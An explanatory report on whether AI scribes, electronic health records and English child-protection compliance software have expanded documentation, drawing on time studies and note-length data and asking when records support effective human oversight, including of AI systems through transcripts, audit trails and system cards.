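# Why efficiency tools often expand paperwork, and what that means for AI-assisted oversight

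## What does it mean for a tool to expand paperwork?

Organisations buy software to cut the time their staff spend on records, but in several fields, most visibly medicine and financial and safety compliance, the records have kept growing after the software arrived. The newest tools write the records themselves. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) timed 12 Dutch family doctors through 535 consultations, about half of them with a scribe. The doctors spent 42.7 seconds less on documentation per consultation with the scribe, even counting the time to check and correct the draft, but their notes were longer. The treatment plan section had 57% more words but only 18% more items such as prescriptions and referrals. The number of examination findings and measurements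 in the notes fell by a fifth.

The doctor saved most of a minute, and the next person to open the file had more text to read, with fewer measurements in it. The study doesn't establish whether the extra words were useful or were "note bloat", the medical term for notes lengthened by copied, templated or irrelevant text.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Someone who complains that a tool has expanded paperwork may mean any of four things:

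- There is more text, because people file more records or longer ones.
- Writer time has gone up: people spend longer producing and correcting records.
- Reader load has gone up: anyone who wants to use or check a record has more to get through.
- Oversight is no better for all the extra material, or is worse.

Writing and reading together make up the documentation load. Evidence for one of the claims is often weak evidence for the next.

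AI scribes do not always make notes longer. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a second study with the Dutch pattern. But *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that notes clinicians wrote with a scribe were about 690 characters shorter than comparable notes without one, on an average length of roughly 10,000 characters. Those clinicians also spent 73 fewer seconds per patient on documentation during the shift, but nine more seconds afterwards.

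Writer time includes more than typing. With a scribe, some of the work moves from composing to supervising, which includes reading and correcting the draft, checking for omissions, and deciding when not to use the tool. *Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers' emotional wellbeing*, a review of the research, warns that satisfaction scores and system logs may both miss part of this supervising work.

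Reader load falls largely on people who didn't write the document and may have had no say in buying the tool. It was already heavy before AI scribes. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* cites estimates that outpatient clinicians spend close to 80 minutes a day reviewing charts before appointments. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analyses an online discussion in which one clinician wrote of looking forward to the new scribe "until I read some of my partners' notes".

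An invented clinic shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. The clinic sees 20 patients a day. A doctor writes a 240-word note in five minutes, and a colleague reads it in one minute. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* uses about the same reading speed for its estimates. Then the clinic buys an AI scribe. The doctor now checks and trims a draft in four minutes, and the final note has 360 words.

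| | Before the scribe | With the scribe | With the scribe and four more visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records per day | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Words per record | 240 | 360 | 360 |
| Minutes to write one | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Minutes to read one | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Words per day | 4,800 | 7,200 | 8,640 |
| Writing minutes per day | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Reading minutes per day, for each reader | 20 | 30 | 36 |

With the scribe and the same 20 patients, text and reader load both rise by half, while writer time falls by a fifth. A manager who surveys only the doctors will hear, correctly, that the scribe saves them time. If the clinic then fits in four more visits, the reader's load rises further and most of the doctors' time saving disappears, which economists call a rebound.

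Whether the clinic as a whole saves time depends on how often each note is read. The scribe saves one minute of writing per note but adds half a minute to each reading, so two full readings cancel the saving. Hospital notes can be viewed far more often than that. Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, counted 4,036 views of 250 daily notes at two teaching hospitals, about 16 views each. Many of those were probably glances at one section, which a longer note might not slow much. Still, a study that times only the author measures just one of possibly a dozen or more people who spend time on the note.

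### What a record is for

People keep records to remember, to get paid, to defend themselves if something goes wrong, and to let others check the work. A clinical note serves all these purposes at once. *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* (Frayha, 2025) lists clinicians and patients as the audiences for paper notes, and adds billing departments, insurers, risk managers, malpractice lawyers and quality monitors for today's notes. Note writers disagree about which audience is the main one. In focus groups that Payne and colleagues ran, some participants treated the daily note as a billing document, others as a note to themselves or a message to colleagues. Participants gave this disagreement as one reason notes vary so much in length and content.

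Each purpose a clinical note serves adds material to it. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians at a Californian health system why they change the AI scribe's drafts. A cancer specialist has to "list everything, just to be able to bill". A neurosurgeon makes sure the history shows enough weeks of physical therapy, because the insurer will not approve an operation without them. Another specialist writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient turns out to have it. The same clinicians also cut text, because colleagues have to read the notes and, as one clinician said, "AI is long" and "We're pressed for time".

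Billing and legal defence reward completeness, but someone checking the work is looking for the one thing that is out of place. An item that satisfies the insurer appears in the same paragraph as one that should worry the next doctor, and looks no different. Important information gets harder to find as notes lengthen. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes this point about details such as a patient's transport problems. Those details may matter a great deal to whoever arranges care at home, and hardly at all to someone deciding on a diagnosis.

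But a longer record is sometimes better for the reader. The nurses and therapists in the focus groups preferred detailed notes, which helped them follow the plan and talk to families, though they wanted the laboratory and radiology sections removed. Some defensive writing also helps a checker. If a doctor records why they ruled out a diagnosis, the note protects them in court and lets a colleague find errors in the reasoning. Length is therefore a fairly rough sign that a record may be serving somebody other than the reader.

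### When a record supports oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which people monitor the system and intervene when they need to, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. On that view, the amount of monitoring or the number of signatures is beside the point. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what the person doing it must have:

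- power to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a dead stop button does not give;
- enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it;
- self-control, including the ability to stay attentive through a dull shift;
- intentions that fit the role, so that the person wants to reduce the risk.

A person can lack all of these and still be called an overseer. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), someone who must click "approve" on every decision without judging any of them is part of the process but does not oversee it.

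Substantive oversight is checking by someone who can find a problem and change what happens as a result. A record supports this kind of oversight if it could lead someone to find a problem and act in time.

A record can fail the test because it lacks a trace of the problem or because it comes too late. In the Dutch consultations, doctors often did not say their examination findings aloud, so the scribe could not write them down, and the doctors did not fully fill the gap by hand. At the teaching hospitals, authors signed 29% of daily notes after four in the afternoon, and nobody else can open a note until its author signs it. Notes signed before noon got more readers than later ones, particularly among doctors, but not among nurses, who work through the night. Even an accurate note that appears at ten in the evening does little to help with a decision the day team made at three.

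Action can be "in time" even if it comes after the first harm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from slower work on data gathered over days or weeks, which can lead developers to retrain or redesign a system. A log that nobody reads until after an accident passes the test if it helps someone prevent the next one. A record that fails the test may still be worth keeping for payment or memory, but it should not count as a safeguard.

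The test measures reader load in time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time one item takes to review properly, and C the reviewers' available time. In the invented clinic, a senior doctor has 20 minutes a day to check notes. Before the scribe, 20 notes at 1 minute each take 20 minutes, so the doctor can read them all. With the scribe, each note takes 1.5 minutes and the total rises to 30, so the doctor must leave a third of the notes unread or read all of them less carefully. Naito presents the inequality as a hypothesis that still needs measurement, but points to evidence from patent offices. When promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are on average less likely to be valid.

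Making writing easier need not have this result. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers of scientific papers who can ignore a paper, trust it on its author's reputation, or use some of their limited attention to check it. As writing gets easier, papers multiply but readers have no more attention to give, so they check a shrinking group of authors in the middle, ignoring unknown authors and trusting well-known ones. How many authors they check depends on the ratio A·c/κ, where A is the attention available, c is the cost of writing and κ is the attention one check takes. If AI lowers κ by a larger proportion than c, the ratio rises and readers check more authors. This is a theoretical result with no data behind it yet, but it identifies the quantity to watch, which is the attention a check takes relative to the cost of writing.

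The test also doesn't require a human to read every line. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that automated checks can help, as can limits on what a system may do without further permission. Both let a reviewer spend limited time on the decisions that matter most. The reviewer still needs usable evidence and the authority to act on it.

### The records that AI systems and their developers produce

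The same questions apply to newer kinds of documents, such as audit trails, which are time-ordered records of who or what did which action that someone can check later. The hospital study used software that recorded a username, job role and time whenever anyone opened a note. The researchers could learn from this record that a nurse had opened a note at nine in the evening, but not whether the nurse noticed anything wrong in it.

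A transcript is the log of one run of an AI system, including the instructions it received, its stated reasoning, its calls to outside tools and its outputs. Transcripts matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A transcript can serve as an audit trail, but it contains much more text than a list of actions, and the stated reasoning may not fully explain why the system acted as it did.

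The other documents come from the companies that develop AI models. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing document on how the developer will judge and handle severe risks across its models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Readers can challenge a particular step in that argument, which is harder to do with a report that lists test results and leaves the conclusion to them.

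A document's value for oversight also depends on when people read it. A system card comes out with the model, so an outside reader who finds a flaw can influence a later fix or the next release, but not the launch. Inside the company, a draft with the same text might reach someone who can delay the launch, and it would then do more for oversight.

### What would show that the tool caused the growth

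Suppose an organisation buys a records system and its records double in length over ten years. The system may be responsible, but in that time payment rules also change, legislators add duties and patients get older, and any of these can lengthen a record. The organisation may also have bought the system because its paperwork was already growing. In that case, the system might have slowed the growth, even though a before-and-after chart would make it look like the cause.

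A tool's effect is easier to judge against a group that worked without it over the same period. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of early studies, includes a study of 3,442 physicians. Time in notes fell by 0.5 minutes per visit (from 5.3 to 4.8) among those who used an AI scribe, and by 0.3 minutes (from 5.0 to 4.7) among colleagues who did not. If the users would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues, the scribe accounts for the difference of 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, per visit.

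That "if" matters because people who take up a new tool differ from people who do not. The 12 Dutch doctors were volunteers, good with computers and fairly young, and the study had no comparison group without the scribe. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (2025) partly addresses this problem by comparing users with non-users who have similar measured characteristics. Random assignment also accounts for unmeasured characteristics. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes or continue as usual for two months. A difference between these groups is hard to attribute to anything but the scribe or chance.

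That trial's main outcome was the time physicians spent in notes, a typical focus. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) reviewed six published evaluations of AI scribes in real use and found that they mostly measured efficiency and clinician satisfaction, usually against a period before the tool arrived. None reported a structured comparison of how faithfully AI-written and human-written notes kept the patient's story. To learn about oversight, researchers running a trial would need to give readers notes from both groups, some with a known error, and record how many errors they catch, how long it takes, and whether they could still have acted on them.

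## Did electronic health records give doctors more paperwork?

Doctors' notes in the United States have grown much longer since electronic health records (EHRs) became standard, and a lot of the added text repeats older text. It is less clear whether doctors spend more time writing them, and the average time per note fell between 2020 and 2023. Most of the research is American. The HITECH Act of 2009 gave hospitals and practices financial incentives to replace paper charts with EHRs, and many did.

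Doctors use an EHR to write visit notes, order tests and drugs, read colleagues' notes and answer patients' messages, so "time in the EHR" includes a lot of work that isn't record-keeping.

### How much notes have grown

In the most careful study of note length, *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) counted the words in 2.7 million notes from office visits at Oregon Health & Science University between 2009 and 2018. This large teaching hospital uses software from Epic Systems, as do most of the places in this section. The median note grew by 60%, from 401 words to 642. Notes grew by about half in primary care and by 84% in adult specialties.

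To check whether longer notes simply contained more information, the researchers compared each note with the last one the same author had written for the same patient, using software that lines up two texts and finds passages that match word for word. They defined redundancy as the share of a note's words that fall in those passages. For example, a 600-word note in June that repeats 300 words of the March note in the same order is 50% redundant. Among the roughly one million notes with a suitable earlier note, median redundancy rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018.

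Combining the median note length with the median redundancy suggests that repeated text accounts for around three-quarters of the growth. The typical note went from about 190 repeated words in 2009 to almost 380 in 2018, while new words rose from about 210 to 265. This split is approximate because the redundancy figure comes from a smaller set of notes than the length figure, but doctors seem to have written somewhat more new text as well.

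Redundancy is an imperfect measure of note bloat. An old sentence counts as new if a doctor rewords it, as does a long list of laboratory results that the software copies from elsewhere in the chart, if the list was not in the previous note. Some repetition is also useful. The history of a patient with stable diabetes should read much the same at each visit, and repeating it saves the next doctor from opening an older note. Rule and colleagues accept that long or repetitive notes are not harmful in themselves, and they did not link the notes to patient outcomes.

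For the last two years of the decade, the researchers could also see how the text got into the notes. In 2018, note writers typed an average of 29% of it and copied 15% from elsewhere. The remaining 56% came from templates, which are prepared layouts that can insert headings, stock phrases and data from the chart. Templates supplied nearly four times as much text as copying, which commentators often blame for note bloat. They can also insert a default examination finding that nobody observed. That is probably worse than repetition for someone checking the work, because an invented normal finding looks exactly like a real one.

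Notes were about 1.6% longer for each additional percentage point of templated text, and about 1.5% longer for each additional point of copied text. This doesn't prove that templated or copied text made the notes longer, since doctors may both use more templates and write more when a patient's case is complicated. The data also cover only two years, so they can't show whether the share of templated text grew over the decade.

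Note length also depended on who was writing, even though everyone used the same system. Trainee doctors wrote notes 26% longer than their seniors did, but with less repetition. Staff who joined the hospital later also wrote longer notes, so part of the growth came from staff turnover. Rule and colleagues estimated that a doctor who arrived in 2018 would write 26% more than a similar doctor who arrived in 2005 and was writing in the same year. They could not explain the difference. Perhaps the newcomers had trained on electronic templates and had never got used to short notes.

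The data describe growth after the hospital adopted its EHR, with no comparison to paper records, because the system was installed in 2005 and 2006, about three years before the first note in the study.

### Paper against computer

In the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s, researchers compared electronic and paper records directly. They timed staff before and after an electronic system arrived, or gave it to one group and left another on paper. Nurses usually saved time, and bedside computers cut their documentation time per shift by about a quarter on average. Doctors usually took longer with a computer. Documenting each patient took them about 17% longer at the bedside, and entering orders took two to four times as long as on paper. One likely reason is that nurses mostly filled in standard forms, which suit a computer, while doctors wrote free text.

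Evaluations in the first three months after installation tended to show better results than later ones. If the only problem were learning the system, we would have expected results to improve over time. Hospitals may have withdrawn the extra support by the time of the later evaluations, or doctors may have begun to use more features. But the early and late evaluations covered different systems, all now more than twenty years old.

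A later review, *The impact of eHealth use on general practice workload*, covers pre-pandemic research on family doctors. Of the EHR effects it catalogued, 62% were increases in workload, 26% were decreases and 11% were no change. Results varied widely. In one study, doctors saved 44 minutes a day after five months with an EHR, while in another they had to type the same information twice. The tally counts a trivial effect in a small clinic as heavily as a large effect in a big one, and "workload" includes more than documentation. The review is fair evidence that EHRs often failed to save family doctors work, but it doesn't measure how much work they added.

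### Where the hours go

For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), observers followed 57 American doctors in four specialties for 430 hours, and 21 of the doctors also kept diaries of their evenings. The doctors spent nearly two hours on the EHR and other desk work for every hour with patients. Doctors did desk work in the paper era too, and the study had no comparison group using paper records. It therefore can't show how much of this work EHRs added, although people often quote the ratio as an effect of computers.

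Observers are expensive, so later researchers used the EHR's own logs of user activity. In *Tethered to the EHR*, Arndt, Beasley and colleagues (2017) analyzed three years of logs from 142 family doctors in Wisconsin. They counted 355 minutes of EHR use per full-time doctor each weekday, 86 of them outside clinic hours. Documentation took 84 minutes and the inbox another 84. Doctors spent 60 minutes reading other notes, almost three-quarters as long as they spent documenting.

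A doctor reading an open note looks the same in such logs as one examining a patient, so the researchers stopped counting after 90 seconds without activity. They chose that limit after a medical student watched 14 of the doctors for 63 hours. The student's observations broadly matched the logs.

*More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024) followed 141 primary care doctors in the same health system from 2019 to 2023. The table gives their average minutes of EHR use per eight hours of scheduled appointments.

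| Activity | May 2019 to February 2020 | April 2022 to March 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | 124.6 | 127.5 | +2% |
| Entering orders | 39.2 | 62.4 | +59% |
| Inbox | 57.4 | 71.4 | +24% |
| Reviewing charts | 55.4 | 62.6 | +13% |
| All EHR use | 362.9 | 391.3 | +8% |

Total EHR time rose by almost half an hour, but time in notes rose only slightly. When Arndt, Micek and colleagues recalculated the figures per full-time week, the increase in note time was no longer distinguishable from chance. Total EHR time still rose, from 1,227 to 1,310 minutes a week, according to their supplementary tables.

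Much of the extra work came through the inbox. Patients' requests for medical advice rose by 55%, partly because more patients had signed up to the online portal and partly because the pandemic had changed what they expected. Answering a worried patient by message is medical care, even if nobody has set aside time for it, so it would be odd to call all of this paperwork. The rise in orders is harder to explain, and the researchers could only guess that doctors were dealing with more complicated problems without a visit.

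The 355 minutes from the earlier study and the 391 from the later one can't be read as a trend, because they measure different things. The first is minutes per weekday for a full-time doctor, and the second is minutes per eight hours of appointments. The later logs also stopped counting after five seconds without activity. They therefore missed a good deal of reading, since people can easily spend longer than that on a paragraph without touching the mouse.

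The Wisconsin doctors are not unusual. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* found that American doctors average nearly six hours of active EHR use per eight hours of scheduled care. The figure is higher in primary care and lower in fields such as dermatology. The 2025 and 2026 timings described earlier come from studies of AI scribes, so they can't extend this series.

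### Is the software to blame, or the rules?

Some researchers blame American payment rules for doctors' paperwork. In a 2018 article on burnout, Downing, Bates and Longhurst argued that government requirements for pointless documentation bloat notes and create the inefficiency that EHRs were supposed to remove. According to Pullen, who summarised the article for a rheumatology magazine, they wanted billing and other rules changed so that doctors could cut notes to the essentials. A doctor who reviewed the article in JournalFeed's *The Real Cause of Burnout in the EHR Era* agreed about the rules but added, "I'm not letting the vendors off the hook so easily."

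One way to separate the two is to look at clinicians who use the same software in other countries. If Epic's design explained the burden, clinicians abroad should spend about as long in it as Americans do. *Assessment of Electronic Health Record Use Between US and Non-US Health Systems* (Holmgren et al., 2021) compared American health systems with those in Canada, Europe, the Middle East and Oceania, using logs from January to August 2019 that covered most of Epic's outpatient customers. American clinicians actively used the EHR for an average of 90.2 minutes a day, compared with 59.1 minutes elsewhere.

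Notes account for about a third of that gap. American clinicians spent 40.7 minutes a day on notes, compared with 30.7 for clinicians in other countries, according to ACEP Now's *U.S. Clinicians Spend More Time with EHR Than Counterparts in Other Countries*. Americans spent more than twice as long as their foreign counterparts on orders (19.5 minutes against 8.75) and the inbox (12.5 against 4.8). They also received 33.8 messages a day, compared with 12.8 elsewhere.

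So the software alone does not determine how long clinicians spend using it. But the comparison is only limited evidence that billing rules cause the difference, because countries also differ in how many patients a clinician sees in a day, how much help the clinician has and whether patients can send messages, any of which could change the minutes per day. Even if American rules explained the whole difference in note time, they would account for only 10 of the 40.7 minutes American clinicians spent on notes each day, since clinicians in other countries still spent about half an hour.

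### What happened when the billing rules changed

In January 2021 the US government changed one of the rules that critics blamed most for the paperwork. Until then, the fee for an office visit had depended partly on how many items of the patient's history and examination the doctor documented. Afterwards, doctors could set the billing level by the difficulty of their medical decisions or by the time they spent, but they kept the same software. If the old rule had been the main reason notes were long, notes should have become shorter.

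Doctors' notes did not get shorter when coding rules meant to reduce documentation took effect in January 2021. Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023), in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'*, examined 1.7 billion notes by 166,318 outpatient clinicians. The average note grew 8%, from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023. It was 4,680 characters in December 2020 and 4,698 in January 2021, and most of the later growth came after the end of 2021.

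Over the same three years, the average time per note fell from 5.4 minutes to 4.8. Because notes also got longer, clinicians produced about a fifth more text per minute of writing. At a steady reading speed, the average note now takes 8% longer to read, although it takes 11% less time to write. The researchers work for Epic, which sells the software and benefits from evidence that it saves time. The finding that notes got longer is less convenient for the company, which makes it a little easier to trust.

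The fall in writing time may have little to do with the reform. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare* tracked 18,392 doctors in four specialties and found that documentation time per visit was already falling slightly before January 2021 and kept falling afterward. By the last period of the study, doctors were spending 6.6 to 16.2 seconds less per visit than before the reform, depending on the specialty, a saving too small for most of them to notice.

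Doctors' impressions are a poor guide to whether a reform has saved them time. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* compares what doctors believed about the reform with logs of their documentation time. Logged time fell by an average of 1.16 minutes per visit, a drop that could just about be due to chance. Doctors whose time had fallen further were no more likely to report that the reform had saved them time. In one part of the survey, those who had spent longest on documentation beforehand were more likely to report a saving. A survey alone could therefore have suggested that the reform worked for the doctors it was most meant to help, even if their documentation time had not changed.

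Notes may have stayed long for several reasons. Many doctors probably kept the templates they had built for the old rules, since removing a section takes effort and leaving it in takes none. Other payers, courts and quality programmes still had their own demands. The Californian cancer specialist who described listing everything in order to bill spoke to Guo and colleagues years after the reform. Notes might also have grown faster without the reform. This is hard to test within the United States because the new rules applied to clinicians across the country at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Foreign clinicians using the same software would make a reasonable comparison group, if researchers followed both groups from before 2021.

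### How some doctors wrote less

Individual doctors varied widely around these averages. In Epic's data, about 40% of clinicians shortened their notes between 2020 and 2023, and nearly 90% reduced the time they spent on each one. The tenth of clinicians who shortened their notes the most, a group that included surgeons, psychiatrists and primary care doctors, went from 5,315 characters to 3,733. The tenth who lengthened theirs the most went from 3,601 characters to 5,688 while spending about the same time on each note. They had started with by far the shortest notes, so some of the increase may be a return to their normal length after an unusual few months.

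Most doctors who shortened their notes did not also reduce the time they spent writing them. *I had not time to make it shorter* (2023), by Apathy and colleagues, uses data on 130,079 doctors from January to May 2021. Of these, 15,647 reduced only the length of their notes, 15,417 reduced only the time they took, and 6,793, or about one in twenty of the whole sample, reduced both.

Doctors who shortened their notes mostly used less copied text (down 19%) and less templated text (down 17%). Doctors who saved time instead typed less themselves (down 27%) and had more text from other members of the team (up 21%). Some of that time was saved by shifting work to colleagues, which may not reduce the clinic's total documentation load. Cutting copied and templated text helps the reader most but saves the writer little time, because inserting it took almost none.

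How an organisation sets up its software also seems to matter. In Epic's data, 30 organisations cut their average note length by at least 5%, while 167 increased it by at least that much. Where notes got shorter, the share of text from Epic's insertion tools fell from 59.6% to 57.2%. Where notes got longer, the share of copied text rose from 17.1% to 18.9%. Copied text also rose slightly where notes got shorter, from 15.2% to 15.4%, according to Bartelt and colleagues' table, although their text says it fell.

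Experiments with templates give stronger support. Rule and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals that introduced a standard template and trained junior doctors in documentation. The doctors then wrote shorter, better notes and finished them sooner. Two single-hospital studies of pediatricians had similar results. This work led to advice to stop importing long lists automatically and to prompt doctors for their own thinking. So an EHR can also produce short notes if someone sets it up that way.

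### What electronic records gave in return

Longer notes would be worthwhile if they improved care, and electronic records have advantages over paper. Several people can open the same chart at once, from different buildings, and nobody has to decipher handwriting. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review of research from many countries, describes clinicians who felt their workload had fallen because records were easier to get at and colleagues communicated better. In one trial it covers, clinicians on ward rounds reported a lower mental workload with electronic records than with paper on all six scales. The review also lists extra work, including entering data twice where two systems don't connect.

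The evidence on safety is mixed. Rule and colleagues credit the move from paper with safer use of medicines and closer adherence to clinical guidelines. But Arndt, Beasley and colleagues found little evidence that having doctors enter their own orders made patients safer, and order entry is one of the tasks that take doctors the most time.

More time in the EHR may also do some good. *More Tethered to the EHR* cites research by Rotenstein and colleagues in which primary care doctors who spent longer in the EHR scored better on preventive care and on managing chronic disease. The link appeared mainly among doctors who saw patients half-time or less and had fewer patients than average. Perhaps only they had enough time to use the record well. But such scores often depend on what doctors have recorded, so a doctor who documents every screening test may score higher than an equally good colleague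 who doesn't.

### What each kind of study can show

A randomised trial comparing paper records with a modern EHR would answer the question best, but few hospitals could now put half their doctors back on paper. Each of the available study designs leaves part of the question unanswered.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing staff on paper and on computer | Whether one system changed the time staff needed | Whether current software has the same effect |
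| Measuring stored notes over many years | How long and how repetitive notes became | Why they grew, and whether readers wanted the extra text |
| EHR activity logs | Which tasks take up the time, and how the mix changes | How long the same tasks took on paper |
| Comparing countries that use one vendor's software | Whether the burden varies when the vendor is the same | Which difference between the countries matters |
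| Before and after the billing reform | Whether notes became shorter once the rule had gone | How long notes would be without the reform |

The firmest finding, supported by several study designs, is that longer notes are linked to templated and copied text. In Oregon, notes with more of this text were longer. Organisations whose notes grew had increased their copying, and doctors who shortened their notes did so mainly by cutting inserted text. However, all three results come from users of Epic's software, and other systems may make it easier or harder to insert such text.

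## Did compliance software add paperwork in social work, business and government?

Compliance software probably did add paperwork in English child protection, although the new rules that came with it would have added some anyway. The evidence is much weaker for American companies and for the forms the public fills in for the US government, because the available figures don't separate the effect of the software from that of the laws behind it. The records in this section exist largely so that somebody can check the work, whereas doctors write notes mainly to treat patients and get paid. It therefore matters more here if the records don't help the checker.

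### Child protection by form and deadline

The Integrated Children's System (ICS) was a national scheme of electronic forms and procedures for social workers in England and Wales. Councils bought the software from different suppliers and introduced it in stages around 2007 and 2008, but central government prescribed the forms and the steps. The scheme followed a 2003 public inquiry into the death of Victoria Climbié, a child known to several social services departments. The inquiry criticised how social workers had handled early reports about her, and the ICS was meant to keep a permanent record of each step.

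A department had one day to decide how to respond to a report of concern about a child and log its decision. If it chose an initial assessment, it had seven days to see the child and complete the assessment. The form typically ran to ten pages, according to Wastell, White and Broadhurst in *The Chiasmus of Design*. It had well over twenty free-text boxes, on subjects such as the child's self-care skills and the family's social integration, and each child in a family needed a separate record. In one council, on-screen traffic lights showed how much time was left.

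The researchers spent about 240 days observing assessment teams in five councils from 2007, and held 60 interviews and 10 focus groups. In all five councils, staff had found the same shortcut, which they called "front and back-ing". They filled in the referral at the front of the form and the decision at the back, and left out the middle, which was about the child. The researchers read 65 records in one council and found little information in them. What there was had been scattered across so many boxes that it was hard to form a picture of the family. On screen, they struggled to distinguish what a social worker had typed from the form's own headings and notes. Workers also pasted the same text repeatedly, or wrote one general account to fit all the children in a family.

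So the reader had a long document, and much of its length came from the form itself. It was also hard to correct, because the system locked entries after 24 hours and staff then needed special permission to change them.

The deadlines also made some records misleading. Some teams logged an assessment as complete to meet the target, then kept the case open while they found out more. This was probably good for the child, but anyone checking the figures would have believed the work was finished. One social worker described a manager who pointed out that the form recorded only whether the child "has been seen", so it would count if a teacher had seen the child. White and two colleagues wrote in the magazine Community Care that the system had nowhere to explain a missed deadline, so if parents refused to let a social worker in, the statistics showed only that the council was late.

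*When policy o'erleaps itself* (White, Wastell and colleagues, 2010), a later paper from the project, attributes the disruption to rigid performance management and a centrally prescribed way of working, both of which the ICS enforced. That makes it hard to blame the software alone. A paper form with a seven-day deadline would also have tempted people to skip pages, although it would not have flashed a warning or locked them out.

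This fieldwork is good evidence about how staff filled in the records, since observers found the same habits in five councils. It is weaker evidence about time, because workers complained that recording crowded out visits but *The Chiasmus of Design* gives no measurements of the hours they spent at the screen. The paper also calls its own tone deliberately polemical and concentrates on teams under pressure. Teams with fewer referrals and more staff relied less on risky shortcuts.

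### Hours before and after the system

*How Social Workers Spend Their Time* (Holmes, McDermid and colleagues, 2009) is the best source on social workers' hours. It draws on focus groups in six councils that still used paper files in 2001–02, and in six others that had the ICS in 2007–08. Social workers estimated how long each task took for a child in foster care with no additional needs. "Other work" in the table includes recording, meetings with other professionals and travel.

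| Task | With child and family, 2001–02 | With child and family, 2007–08 | Other work, 2001–02 | Other work, 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a first placement | 2 h | 7 h 43 min | 8 h 15 min | 11 h 55 min |
| Supporting the placement, per month | 4 h | 9 h 25 min | 4 h 30 min | 13 h 13 min |
| Reviewing the case | 0 h | 2 h 56 min | 5 h 15 min | 15 h |
| Going to court for a care order | 14 h 30 min | 10 h 25 min | 64 h | 28 h 10 min |

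For the monthly task, time spent on other work nearly tripled, but time with the child and family also more than doubled. This doesn't fit the common account that the computer simply took social workers away from children. Average caseloads had fallen from 21 children to 14, which left more time for each child.

The later estimates are probably too high. Social workers reported averaging 14 children on their caseload and a 46-hour week, which allows about 14 hours a month for each child even if they do nothing else. The table gives more than 22 hours for the monthly task alone. Some of that may be colleagues' time, but Holmes and colleagues noticed in another study that focus group participants tend to recall their most demanding cases. The 2001–02 figure of 8.5 hours passes the same check, so the real increase was probably smaller than the table suggests.

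Much of the increase also had nothing to do with software. Councils had set up panels of senior managers to approve placements, and social workers had to prepare a written case and attend the panel. They also met other agencies more often. The ICS and its computers did add some work. The forms for care plans and reviews were longer than the old ones, and staff had to click through several screens to add a line or two. In 20 of the 47 later focus groups, people had lost work when the system crashed. One social worker needed a whole day to complete a placement record for the first time, compared with 30 minutes before, though staff expected to get faster with practice.

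People's general impressions were again gloomier than their detailed accounts. Social workers told Holmes and colleagues that 80–90% of their time went on work away from families, but their estimates for the monthly task put it at 58%. This is a reason to be cautious about similar figures from campaigns. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, said that paperwork and recording took 87% of the time social workers spent on a first assessment, as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Munro criticises 'tickbox' child protection regime, but recommends retention of inspections*. The professional association BASW England (2023) put administration at close to 80% of social workers' time. If that is even roughly right, heavy paperwork persisted years after the ICS stopped being compulsory.

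There is moderate evidence that the ICS added to recording work, but only weak evidence about how much. The two rounds covered different councils, and Holmes and colleagues had collected the data for another purpose, to work out what services cost.

### What the Munro Review concluded

In 2010 the government asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review child protection in England. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) concluded that the system had become "over-bureaucratised and focused on compliance". She recommended abolishing fixed deadlines for assessments because they distorted practice, while keeping the principle that help should come promptly. She thought inspectors should look at whether children had been helped rather than whether staff had followed procedure.

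Munro considered record-keeping central to protecting children, but her review's first report noted that practitioners found the ICS forms repetitive, poor for judging risk and an obstacle to telling a child's story. She wanted software that kept a continuous narrative of each case and that councils could adapt. She thought the needs of frontline staff should normally take priority when they conflicted with managers' demands for data.

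The government had already dropped the requirement to use the Integrated Children's System, but most councils still had software built around it. Munro also found that most of the bureaucracy holding social workers back came from councils' own procedures, finance rules and poor computer systems. Scrapping the national forms could therefore remove only part of that bureaucracy.

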